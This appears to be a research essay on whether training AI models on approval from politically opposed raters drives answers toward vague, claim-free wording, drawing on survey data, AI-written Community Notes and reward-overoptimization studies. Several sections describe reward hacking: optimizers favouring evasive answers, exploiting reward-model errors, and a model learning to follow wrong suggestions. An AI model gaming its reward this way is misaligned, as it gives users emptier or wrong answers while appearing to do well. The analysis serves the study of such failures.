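The claim stayed in one case, became softer in another and disappeared in the third. A scientist who co-wrote *Defogging Climate Change Communication* and was a lead author of an IPCC chapter thinks critical comments can lead writers to avoid clear statements, which would be consistent with the softer wording.

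The comparison with AI answers is loose, and in one respect it makes the reward look better than it is. Governments must agree that the summary is consistent with the full scientific report, and the scientists are present to explain and defend it. An agreement-based reward has no such report to check answers against, so only the approval scores can keep a disputed fact in an answer.

### If approval doesn't add up

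Real approval can't rise forever, so v probably shrinks as claims accumulate. Stray and colleagues point out that people may also like longer answers less because they are harder to read. Both effects would limit how many claims an optimizer adds, but they wouldn't make an empty answer the best one.

A more serious problem is that people may be offended that an answer includes the other side at all. Stray and colleagues attribute large losses of approval on some issues to this. One participant, reading a balanced answer on school vouchers, wrote that there were not two sides to consider. Part of the loss would then be a fixed penalty, applied once however many opposing claims follow. Suppose the penalty is 0.25 and each opposing claim lowers approval by only another 0.05, with v and b as before. A single matched pair then leaves both groups at 0.40, worse than the empty answer, but two pairs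 bring them to 0.55. The answer with one pair would be the worst of the three, and an optimizer that tried adding a little content to the empty answer would get lower approval.

Alternatively, people might object less to the other side's best fact once they have seen their own. An answer containing both facts would then get more approval than the model predicts.

### Whether readers punish emptiness

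The starting approval of 0.5 matters as much as the three effects, and there is evidence that people dislike those who avoid taking sides. *Staying neutral can hurt your reputation, study finds* (Kelly, 2026) describes 11 studies by Gabrielle Adams and her colleagues. In one, 600 people judged the morality of a colleague who supported more immigration, opposed it or claimed to be neutral. They rated the neutral colleague as poorly as one who disagreed with them. *When and Why “Staying out of It” Backfires* (Silver and Shaw, 2022) also examines how attempts to avoid taking sides can go wrong.

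If readers treated an empty answer like an opponent's claim, it would score 0.43 in the model instead of 0.50. That equals the lower of the two scores for an answer with one claim, so the minimum would no longer favour an empty answer over a single claim, and a matched pair of claims would easily beat both.

An experiment with 1,869 Dutch adults points the other way. *Too Important to Ignore?* (2022) had them choose between hypothetical politicians who agreed with them, disagreed with them or made vague statements on six policies. It then calculated the share of voters who would have to agree with a clear position before taking it beat being vague:

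(vague − disagree) / (agree − disagree)

where each term is the chance that a voter picks such a candidate. Put the model's terms into this formula and it becomes (c − v) / (b + c), which exceeds one half exactly when c > 2v + b. The measured share was about 80% on issues that voters cared nothing about and about 55% on those they cared about most. Read literally, then, vagueness would beat even a matched pair, though only narrowly on important issues.

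That reading probably goes too far. Voters often assume that a vague politician privately agrees with them, but in the experiment they did this less on issues they cared about. A politician's claim also commits them to a policy, whereas a chatbot can describe both sides without committing to either. The two sets of results may differ because Adams's participants judged people who openly declared themselves neutral, which left little room to imagine agreement. A chatbot's refusal is closer to declared neutrality than an evasive answer is, since supporters and opponents can each hear something they like in "it could help some workers".

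There is less evidence about AI answers themselves. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that models told to be neutral expressed more ambivalence and that users saw less slant in them, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). But an ambivalent answer can argue both sides well or make no argument at all, so this finding doesn't show whether the answers became vaguer.

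### Softening a claim instead of dropping it

An optimizer can also try to make c smaller, for example by hedging. Minson (2026), in *Ways to keep talking — and maybe find way forward — amid riven times*, advises people to hedge even claims they are sure of when talking to someone who disagrees, and to avoid words like "because" and "therefore", which can sound condescending. In her experiments, people trained in this style seemed more trustworthy and objective to their opponents. Yeomans, Minson and colleagues, in *Conversational receptiveness*, found that messages written in the same style also seemed more persuasive. The style combines hedging with stressing agreement and restating the other person's view, so these results don't show the effect of hedging alone.

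In the model, a hedge can save a lone claim from the minimum only if it reduces offence (c) proportionally more than information (v). If it weakens all three effects by the same proportion, c stays larger than v and the claim is still dropped. If it cuts c from 0.12 to 0.03 and v only from 0.05 to 0.04, the claim survives. Hedging would then rise without a fall in claim density, which is only half of low-content drift. Whether the hedge was evasive would depend on the evidence for the claim.

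Attribution works similarly. Under an early version of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, editors were supposed to present competing views in a form their adherents could more or less accept, and to attribute the views to them. The stated aim was to avoid endless edit wars, which is similar to the aim of an agreement-based reward. A reader may well resent "raising the minimum wage costs jobs" more than "the Congressional Budget Office projected 1.4 million fewer jobs". The attributed version is also easier to check.

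But attribution can also leave a claim with little content. "Critics say it would hurt businesses" is true as long as some critic says so. The guide for detecting political bias in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists phrases like "critics say" as a form of bias when they name nobody, alongside false balance. Attribution can also mislead by making a well-established finding sound like one side's opinion.

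### Measuring v, b and c

Having both groups rate five equally long versions of one answer would be enough to estimate the model. One version has no claims, one has a claim for the first side, one has a claim for the second, one has both claims, and one has a fact that neither side minds, such as the date of the last minimum wage increase. Compared with the version with no claims, a one-sided claim raises approval by v + b in the group it favours and lowers it by c − v in the other. Those two quantities determine whether each condition above holds. For example, the version with both claims beats the one with no claims when v + b is larger than c − v.

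Adding a fact that neither side objects to gives an estimate of v, and b and c can then be found by subtraction if all the claims are about equally informative. The version with both claims tests whether their effects on approval add up. Hedged and attributed versions of the same claims would show which of the three numbers the softer wording changes. Researchers should also ask raters how much they care about the issue, because this strongly affected the Dutch results.

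Stray and colleagues had people rate one-sided and balanced answers but no evasive ones, so their data don't show how an answer with no claims would score. Under the additive model, it should score as much as an answer for the rater's own side plus an answer for the opposing side, minus a balanced one. Their averages give roughly 0.75 + 0.48 − 0.69, or 0.54. This is a rough guess, because the balanced answers may not have contained the same claims as the one-sided ones. But if real evasive answers scored close to 0.54, well below the balanced ones, premise 2 would look weak for value questions. If they scored near 0.69, a small error in the reward model would be enough to put them above the balanced answers.

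## What opposed raters approve of in practice

The answers that Stray and colleagues showed to people on both sides are the most direct test of the first two premises. Community Notes provide many more ratings from people who usually disagree, but they bear on AI answers only by analogy. No developer had strongly optimized either set of texts for these ratings, so the results cover only what opposed readers like before such optimization.

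### Eight answers to each question

Stray and colleagues collected ten questions on each of 20 disputed American issues, nearly all of them from Reddit. The questions ranged from neutral to strongly slanted in either direction. One asked how a $15 minimum wage would benefit anyone. Each of the 200 questions got eight answers. Five were default answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. The other three came from GPT-5.4, which argued each side separately and then condensed the two arguments into a balanced answer. All eight were at most about 150 words long.

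The 7,434 participants, all in the United States, each read four answers, one on each of four issues. For each issue, they first gave their own position, then rated the answer on seven statements without knowing which model had written it. The resulting 208,152 ratings are in a dataset called PARETO. The scores below are for the statement "I approve of this AI response" and range from 0 (strong disagreement) to 1 (strong agreement). A score of 0.69 is an average on that scale and doesn't mean that 69% of people approved.

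| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Lower of the two, averaged over issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
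| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Each answer had only about 19 readers, nine or ten per side, so the data are much better for comparing types of answer than individual answers.

People clearly preferred answers that argued their own side. But replacing a one-sided answer with a balanced one lowered approval by only about 0.06 on the side the first answer had favoured, and raised it by about 0.21 on the other. On these averages, the balanced answer would rank first of the eight whether the two sides' approval was combined by mean, minimum or product. It also had the maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, compared with at most 15% for any other type.

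For premise 1, this means that including the other side's case lowers approval, but only slightly, by an average of under 10% for both sides. Even that may overstate how much raters objected to the opposing arguments, because the word limit meant that adding them required cutting others. Compared with the conservative answer, the balanced one gave conservatives some liberal arguments but only about half as many conservative ones. Part of the 0.06 loss could be disappointment at the shorter case for their own side.

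The loss varied widely by issue, reaching 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on moving police funding to social services. An evasive answer would be most likely to outscore a balanced one on issues like these. Even so, on every issue, at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides.

The penalty for including the other side also depended on what raters were asked. Agreement that an answer was fair fell by no more than 2% on average from one-sided to balanced answers, so a developer who collected fairness ratings would see almost no penalty, while approval ratings would show a small one. Answers to slanted questions got lower approval than answers to neutral questions, so a test that used only neutral survey questions would make agreement look easier than it is in real use.

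### What readers complained about

Participants also explained in their own words what they liked or disliked. Stray and colleagues used language models and manual sorting to draw up lists of common reasons, and a model then tagged the comments. They did this for readers whose average score across the seven statements was at most 0.25 or at least 0.75. Some of the complaints concern emptiness:

| | Default | One-sided | Balanced |
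|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who strongly disliked the answer | 7% | 14% | 4% |
| *Of those, the share who complained of:* | | | |
| Generic or canned talking points | 15% | 12% | 18% |
| Confusing, vague or buzzword-heavy writing | 10% | 6% | 20% |
| False balance | 6% | 7% | 10% |
| Lack of evidence or citations | 10% | 11% | 12% |

Balanced answers look worst on all four complaints, but few people strongly disliked them. Multiplying the rows gives a fairer comparison because it shows each complaint as a share of all readers. About 0.7% of people who read a balanced answer both strongly disliked it and called it generic, compared with about 1% for default answers and 1.7% for one-sided ones. For false balance, the figures are about 0.4% for both balanced and default answers and about 1% for one-sided ones.

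So some readers rate generic answers lower, which counts against premise 2, but the comments don't establish how much lower. Bland answers probably get middling ratings more often than terrible ones, and the analysis left out comments from the roughly 55% of readings that fell between the two cut-offs.

Among people who liked a balanced answer, 88% mentioned its respectful, neutral tone and 66% its balance, but only 13% mentioned accuracy and 3% evidence. Among people who liked a default answer, 24% mentioned accuracy and 10% evidence. An evasive answer can easily sound calm and balanced, so if people reward those qualities, optimizing for their approval does little to make a model include facts.

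Another explanation is that the balanced answers may have had few facts to praise. The one-sided answer that Stray and colleagues print as a sample is GPT's case for ending birthright citizenship, on the grounds that citizenship should follow political allegiance and that the current rule weakens sovereignty. It contains no figures or sources, and little that a fact-checker could test. If the other one-sided answers were similar, the balanced answers condensed from them would also have contained few facts. PARETO would then show that opposed readers tolerate each other's arguments, but not whether they tolerate each other's facts. At least one reader does seem to have welcomed an awkward fact, and liked an answer on the minimum wage because it had made them see that a rise "can hurt people as well".

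The survey included no deliberately empty answer, but its results imply that an evasive answer would have to average more than 0.67 with its less satisfied side to win under the minimum. None of the five default answers reached 0.67. The earlier estimate of 0.54 is also well below it, though that estimate assumed approval is additive, and the abortion result suggests that sometimes it isn't.

### Notes that people on both sides rated

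Facts matter more in Community Notes, because a note usually disputes a specific claim and cites a source. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built an AI note writer that published on X from November 2025 to January 2026. One model searched the web and X for evidence, and another decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, though about half had no human note. Altogether, 42,521 volunteers gave the notes 108,169 ratings.

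Community Notes uses a viewpoint scale that roughly matches left and right in politics. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all called AI notes helpful more often than human notes. Left-leaning raters called AI notes helpful 79.6% of the time and human notes 68.1% of the time. The rates were 89.6% and 76.8% for neutral raters, and 73.1% and 67.5% for right-leaning raters.

AI notes had their smallest lead over human notes among right-leaning raters, and that lead nearly disappeared when Li and Bakker fitted a model that adjusts for how generous each rater is and how well each note does overall. On a scale from 0 to 1, AI notes then scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. A second version of the model places raters on a continuous viewpoint scale, where those between −0.15 and 0.15 count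 as neutral. In this version, the AI advantage falls to zero at about 0.55 on the right, and human notes score higher beyond that point.

Most of the AI notes' advantage came from people who were already easier to please. This matters for an agreement-based reward that uses the minimum, because that reward depends on the lowest approval. The notes' sources, their targets or the label marking them as AI-written could explain why the advantage was smaller among the most sceptical raters, but the ratings can't separate these explanations.

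### More words and more links

The AI notes averaged 35.8 words, about a third more than the human notes' 26.9, and 1.51 links against 1.23. Where Li and Bakker could match those links to a database of news-source ratings, the AI notes' sources scored higher for factual reporting and credibility. This is not the pattern to expect if raters who disagree politically rewarded thin notes.

But the AI notes' length may not be why raters liked them better. Li and Bakker tested this by adding length, number of links, reading difficulty, emotional tone and toxicity to their model. The AI notes' advantage among centrist raters fell only from 0.104 to 0.088, so these features account for about 15% of it. Length on its own had no detectable relationship with ratings.

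In human notes, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of links went with a rating about 0.05 higher. In AI notes, extra links made almost no difference. This may be because the first source matters most. AI notes almost always have one, so readers can already check them without the extra links.

Together these results suggest that raters didn't punish extra material, which is evidence against a strong version of premise 1. They are weaker evidence that raters reward it, which would have to be true for premise 2 to fail. The model also doesn't test whether left and right react differently to longer notes, so lower ratings from one group could cancel higher ratings from the other.

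The AI notes' extra nine words could be another fact or a wordier version of the same one, and nobody counted the claims in either set. Links per 100 words are a crude measure of claim density, and by that measure the AI notes were slightly less dense, at about 4.2 compared with about 4.6 for the human notes. The AI notes were also harder to read, at roughly a tenth-grade level compared with a seventh-grade one.

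Raters can also tick tags to explain their ratings, and the tags come closer to measuring content. The table gives the share of ratings with each tag for AI and human notes, on posts where both had such ratings.

| Tag | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| *Reasons for a helpful or somewhat helpful rating* | | |
| Addresses the claim | 69.0% | 68.3% |
| Important context | 66.3% | 65.4% |
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
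| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| *Reasons for a not helpful or somewhat helpful rating* | | |
| Missing key points | 38.4% | 39.0% |
| Not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Opinion or speculation | 22.4% | 26.7% |
| Missing or unreliable sources | 21.8% | 26.5% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |

The AI notes did better on sources and tone. The differences were too small to distinguish from chance on the three tags most directly about content: addressing the claim, giving important context and missing key points. Raters didn't seem to find the longer notes more informative.

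Raters' most common complaint about both kinds of note was still "Missing key points". This is some evidence against premise 2, because it shows that raters notice omissions and mark notes down for them. A note that avoided every disputed fact would presumably get this tag often.

The biggest difference was that raters called the AI notes unnecessary much more often. Li and Bakker found that this often happened when the AI writer had taken a joke, satire or an opinion literally. The complaint is about correcting the wrong post, so it doesn't show that raters wanted less content in the notes that were needed. Some raters might also call a note unnecessary because they dislike seeing a political ally corrected, in which case the label would hide some of the drawback described in premise 1.

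Volunteers' written suggestions also show what they want. Since February 2026, X has let its AI model Grok draft notes and revise them in response to volunteers' ratings and comments. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) sorts about 10,500 suggestions on these drafts. About 40% challenged a claim, 21% were about whether the post needed a note at all, 16% asked for more context, and only 4% were about editing or formatting.

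De and colleagues then compared notes' bridging scores before and after 285 revisions that had each used at least one suggestion. Scores rose more when the revision responded to a challenge to a claim. Requests for more context were also associated with higher scores, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Scores rose less when suggestions came from raters with extreme viewpoints. So volunteers often ask for more content, but it isn't clear that adding it wins over people who disagree with each other.

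### Why AI notes appear more often

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) appears to provide the strongest evidence against the prediction of drift. The think tank studied 31,464 notes that 24 AI accounts wrote between September 2025 and March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. The AI notes were longer, with a median of 363 characters compared with 245, and had more links, with an average of 2.2 compared with 1.4. On political topics, where agreement should be hardest, X displayed 15.8% of the AI notes and 5.7% of the human ones. De and colleagues found a smaller gap in the same direction for February to May 2026, with 14.1% compared with 9.0%.

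Longer notes with more sources were therefore displayed about twice as often. R Street Institute's length measurement appears to include the links, so part of the difference in length is just web addresses. But much of this success may come from the posts that AI writers choose, and the two studies can be used to check this.

Li and Bakker compared human and AI notes on posts that their AI writer had picked. X displayed 18.0% of the human notes on those posts, twice the rate for human notes in general and the same as the rate for AI notes in the larger study. It displayed only 13.1% of the AI writer's notes. So people seem to do at least as well as AI writers when they write about the kind of post an AI writer picks. The two studies cover overlapping but different periods, and one AI writer may not be typical, but the choice of posts could account for the whole gap between human and AI notes.

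The reason is probably that X offers AI writers only posts that users have already flagged or questioned, which tend to attract attention and ratings. People can write about any post, including cryptocurrency spam that few volunteers will look at. In addition, 17.6% of human notes are on posts the writer considers not misleading, and AI writers can't write such notes. Even if X displayed none of those, the display rate for the remaining human notes would be only 10.8%, so that restriction explains little by itself.

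Timing works against the AI notes. On posts that had both kinds, people had written 66% of their notes before the AI note arrived. Late notes collect fewer ratings, and the median was 22 for AI notes and 51 for human ones, which lowers a note's score and its chance of appearing. Li and Bakker tried several ways to correct for this:

- Among notes with at least 30 ratings, X displayed 27.9% of the AI notes and 27.0% of the human ones.
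- Among 218 notes written within half an hour of a rival on the same post, the rates were 21.6% and 20.7%. The AI notes had a higher average bridging score, 0.28 against 0.24.
- Using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the average scores were 0.21 for AI notes and 0.18 for human ones.

The AI notes' remaining advantage is small. In another comparison, which used the platform's own scores and weighted each post equally, the AI note beat the human one only 46% of the time. The AI notes were longer in all of these comparisons, so length, at least, doesn't seem to have put them at a disadvantage.

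The writer's skill is harder to control for. A writer who researches a post well will probably find more sources, make fewer mistakes and choose a fairer tone, so longer notes would be better liked even if raters didn't care about length. The human writers also range from experts to people writing their first note. Notes from Li and Bakker's system were displayed more often than those of about 85% of individual human writers, although human notes on the same posts did better as a group. A proper test would vary how much one writer says about one post, and none of these studies did that.

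X also screens AI writers for likely approval before volunteers see their notes. Miller and colleagues describe ClaimOpinion, a model trained on past tags and outcomes to predict whether volunteers will find a note helpful. It checks whether a note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. A new AI writer can publish notes to volunteers only after its first 50 score well enough. Of 65 accounts that started this process, 32 went on to publish. Li and Bakker also used the model to filter out their weak notes.

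After that, approval determines how many notes each AI writer can submit. X subtracts the number of notes rated not helpful from the number rated helpful, then divides by the total. An AI writer at 10% on this measure can submit 50 notes a day, and one at 20% can submit 500. Any pool of AI notes therefore contains far more notes from writers that volunteers like than from those they don't. Eight AI writers wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*.

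This screening makes AI and human notes harder to compare, but it is also relevant evidence because it mildly selects for approval across viewpoints. The notes that passed were longer than human notes and had more sources, which is not what we would expect if this selection favored notes with less content. However, the sources are partly required. Miller and colleagues report that at least 95% of a new AI writer's notes must have working links, whatever volunteers think of them. A chatbot trained only on approval would face no such rule.

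## How selection pressure magnifies a flaw in the reward

X's AI writer keeps the best of up to three drafts from each of its models, which is mild selection. Premise 3 is that much stronger selection turns a slight preference for emptier answers into a large change in what people read. The size of that change depends on whether the developer selects drafts or retrains the model, and on what errors the reward model makes in scoring the answers it rates highest.

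### A weak preference under best-of-n

Suppose a model's drafts vary in claim density, and denser drafts tend to score slightly lower, with a correlation of −0.2. Suppose also that scores and densities are normally distributed and linearly related. A draft that scores one standard deviation above average then has, on average, a claim density 0.2 standard deviations below average. Best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring of n drafts, so on average it lowers density, in standard deviations, by 0.2 times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws.

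| n | KL divergence | Expected top score (standard deviations) | Change in claim density (standard deviations) | Claims per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | −0.21 | 5.6 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | −0.35 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | −0.50 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | −0.65 | 4.7 |

The last column assumes that unselected drafts average 6 claims per 100 words, with a standard deviation of 2.

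The divergence column uses the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. Let u be the share of the starting model's drafts that score below a given draft. That draft outscores n − 1 others with probability u^(n−1), so selection multiplies its chance of reaching the user by n × u^(n−1). KL divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier among the selected drafts. Their average log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

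Premise 3 holds here, but the effect grows slowly. Choosing the best of three drafts would lower density by just 0.17 standard deviations, and a tenfold increase from 100 drafts to 1,000 removes only another 0.3 claims per 100 words. Even the best of 1,000 drafts has only somewhat fewer claims than a typical draft, while the evasive minimum-wage answer has none. If the correlation were −0.6, however, density would fall to 2.1 at n = 1,000. So under best-of-n, the size of the flaw matters more than the number of drafts.

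### When the relation isn't a straight line

The same correlation can produce the opposite result. In a hypothetical case, half the drafts are vague and half are full of claims. Vague drafts resemble each other, so their scores cluster around 0.16 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Full drafts include both well-matched and one-sided answers, so their scores spread more widely, around −0.16 with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between being full and scoring well is again about −0.2. Vague drafts score higher on average, but full drafts get nearly all the highest scores, so the vague share of winners falls from 52% at n = 4 to 30% at n = 16 and 5% at n = 100.

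This resembles the earlier case in which one draft in 50 was well matched and more selection fixed the drift. But that fix requires the reward model to score the best drafts correctly, and its errors do the most damage on those drafts.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) generated 60,000 responses to one prompt. They made the proxy reward equal to the true reward except among the responses with the highest proxy scores, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. As n, the number of drafts best-of-n chose from, grew, the true reward of the winning response first rose and then fell. They also tried a softened version of best-of-n, which favours high-scoring drafts without always taking the top one. With the error confined to the top 5% of responses, the softened version had about 10% more true reward than ordinary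 best-of-n from around n = 50.

Fifty drafts are enough because the winner comes from the flawed 5% whenever at least one draft does. With n drafts, the probability of this is 1 − 0.95^n, which is 19% for 4 drafts, 56% for 16, 92% for 50 and over 99% for 100. A reward model that scores 95% of drafts perfectly could therefore be wrong about nearly every answer that users see, and a test on ordinary drafts would hardly reveal it.

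According to Khalaf and colleagues, any bounded true reward must follow one of four courses as n increases: it rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. This seems too strong, because the curve can turn twice if true quality rises, falls and rises again as proxy scores go up. But the four shapes are a useful list of what could happen to claim density. With the mixture of vague and full drafts, claim density falls slightly and then rises. A developer who tested only n = 4 would see a slight fall and might wrongly expect a larger one at n = 100.

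### The overoptimization curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known measurements of this kind, made at OpenAI with models from the GPT-3 family. Those models are now very old, but later researchers still start from the paper's curves and method.

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labeled the one this model scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those comparisons. They then optimized a language model against each small reward model and used the large one to measure the gold reward.

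With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b as constants fitted to the data, the gain in gold reward followed two curves:

- best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The gain peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b × log d, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gain is b × d. The gain falls back to zero when the divergence reaches 4 times its value at the peak for best-of-n, and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

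With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at a divergence of 4, or about 147 drafts, with a gain of 1. The gain is still 0.95 at 1,000 drafts and falls to zero at about 24 million. Best-of-n therefore gives developers a wide margin for error in this example. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

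They explain a and b by two kinds of error. Random noise in the proxy makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward, but can't by itself make it fall. The fall comes mainly from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They had seen optimized models write very long answers where people would prefer short ones. Similarly, if a calm tone went with quality in ordinary answers, a reward model trained on them might overrate answers that are nothing but calm.

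Several other results bear on drift:

- Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced overoptimization, but larger language models suffered about as much of it as smaller ones.
- At a given divergence, a KL penalty brought no more gold reward. It acted like stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.
- Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve answers and to spoil them, so the same KL value doesn't mean the same optimization pressure for both methods.

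*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. Those methods also relied on answer length, especially with smaller models or smaller divergence budgets. Correcting for length didn't stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

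The newest version of these laws adds the amount of rating data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, KL divergence),

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model. Whichever is smaller, log M or the divergence, sets the limit. Optimizing past the point that the data support adds no gain and risks overoptimization. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 drafts per question. As they increased M from 600 to 300,000, the best gold reward closely followed the square root of log M, even when noise had flipped a third of the labels.

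An agreement-based reward needs ratings from each camp, so this law helps estimate how much splitting the data would weaken each camp's reward model. If a developer divided 300,000 comparisons evenly between two camps, each model would lose about a tenth of the improvement that Aouad and colleagues got by going from 600 comparisons to 300,000. That loss seems acceptable, although the model for a camp with few willing raters would fare much worse. Aouad and colleagues haven't tested the law with human ratings or by training the language model.

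They also conclude that optimizing a reward is much like using noisy comparisons to choose among random draws from a normal curve. The normal-curve example is therefore a reasonable first guess about claim density too, as long as the reward model's worst errors aren't among the answers it scores highest.

Related work studies regret, the gap in true reward between the best possible policy and the policy a method produces. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier proof by Huang and colleagues that best-of-n overoptimizes at large n if the reward model's error stays fixed. Aminian and colleagues find that softened selection reduces this overoptimization, especially when the reward model is poor.

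### Wrong predictions and real tastes

In all of these experiments, the gold reward stands for what raters would choose. Gao and colleagues point out that raters' choices may not match what they actually want, a problem the experiments leave out. This omission is serious for agreement-based rewards, because either the reward model's errors or people's real tastes could make answers emptier.

Predicted approval is real approval plus the reward model's error. The covariance of claim density with predicted approval is therefore the sum of its covariances with real approval and with the error. Either could account for a correlation of −0.2, and a developer can't determine which from predicted scores alone.

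| Failure | Predicted approval | Real approval | Claim density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model overrates empty answers | Rises | Rises less than predicted, or falls | Falls |
| Both sides approve of empty answers | Rises | Rises as predicted | Falls |

If the reward model is wrong, real approval eventually falls, as it did when a small error replaced the full answer Q with the empty answer R. But it may rise at first. Suppose that half the variance in predicted scores reflects real approval, which is unrelated to claim density, and the other half is error that favours empty answers. Gao and colleagues' formula for noisy proxies implies that real approval then rises half as much as predicted. At n = 100, predicted approval would rise by 2.51 and real approval by 1.25 on the same scale, while claim density would fall by half a standard deviation. A developer who surveyed users would find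 them happier than before, and would catch the problem only by comparing the size of the improvement with the forecast.

If people really do approve of empty answers, even comparing predicted with real approval won't reveal the problem, because both rise together and the curve shows no overoptimization. A larger reward model or more ratings would make the problem worse, because a more accurate reward model would more reliably give high scores to the empty answers people like. The usual remedy of collecting fresh ratings during training also fails. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a reinforcement-learning run into k rounds, with new ratings for each, should add b × d × log k to the gold reward, but each new round of ratings would repeat the raters' preference for empty answers.

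Balanced answers did well in PARETO's survey, which gives some reason to doubt that people's tastes are the main danger on value questions, but the survey didn't test evasive answers. Only a measure that doesn't depend on approval, such as claim density or a test of what readers have learned, could detect a drift toward vagueness.

### The lowest group and the lowest reward model

One defence against reward-model errors is an ensemble, a set of reward models trained separately for the same job. A worst-case ensemble scores each answer by the lowest of their predictions, so an answer can't win just because one model overrates it. Aouad and colleagues cite studies of ensembles by Coste and colleagues (2023) and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) as a way to reduce overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues are more guarded, writing in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate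 reward hacking".

A worst-case ensemble and the minimum over groups both keep the lowest of several predictions, but the ensemble guards against errors in estimating what any one group thinks, while the minimum over groups guards against real disagreement between people. With one reward model per group, the minimum over groups offers little protection if both models score empty answers too highly. And if an ensemble is trained on everyone's pooled ratings, all its models could give a high score to an answer that one side hates.

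Even a full set of reward models for each group may share a mistake if all of them learned from the same ratings. Suppose all five models for a group estimate approval of answer R at about 61% when it is really 58%. Even the lowest of the five estimates is then too high.

Scoring each answer by the lowest estimate from several models can also favour empty answers, even when no model is biased. Suppose 60% of the less satisfied group approve of the full answer Q and 58% approve of the empty answer R. Five models each estimate these rates correctly on average, but their estimates have a standard deviation of 3 points for Q and only 0.5 points for R. The lowest of five normal draws averages 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so Q scores about 56.5% on average and R about 57.4%. R wins on these scores, although the average of the models' estimates would correctly favour Q.

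It seems plausible that reward models would disagree more about full answers, because stock phrases about complex issues turn up in many training examples, while a particular employment estimate may appear in none. If so, guarding against estimation errors would penalize unfamiliar facts. A developer could avoid this by averaging the models' scores within each group before taking the minimum over groups, and by asking people about answers on which the models strongly disagree.

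### Habits that pay on every question

Best-of-n can only choose among answers the model could already have written. Reinforcement learning changes the weights the model uses for every question, and each round starts from the previous round's model, so small shifts can accumulate.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show how to calculate such shifts. They use "trait" for any measurable property of a model's answers, which could include claim density. A training step makes some answers more likely and others less likely. For a trait that can be read off the text, the change in its average equals

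covariance(trait, new probability / old probability).

The formula is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. It also applies to best-of-n, where the probability ratio is the multiplier n × u^(n−1) from above. A trait that the reward doesn't measure can therefore spread or disappear, depending on whether it tends to occur in answers that training favours.

Their main experiment trained a small language model, with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a suggestion from another person, but the reward depended only on choosing the right option. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test after 100 training updates. The covariance formula tracked this change closely. Copying the suggestion worked on many different questions and was probably easier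 for a small model to learn than arithmetic.

Evasive hedging could be a habit of the same kind, though this is an inference, because the experiment didn't measure vagueness. In a hypothetical set of 100 political questions, evasive wording raises the reward by 0.02 on every question, while a particular pair of matched facts raises it by 0.08 on only the one question it fits. Averaged over all the questions, the evasive habit adds 0.02 and the pair of facts adds only 0.0008, so an optimizer has much more to gain from the habit.

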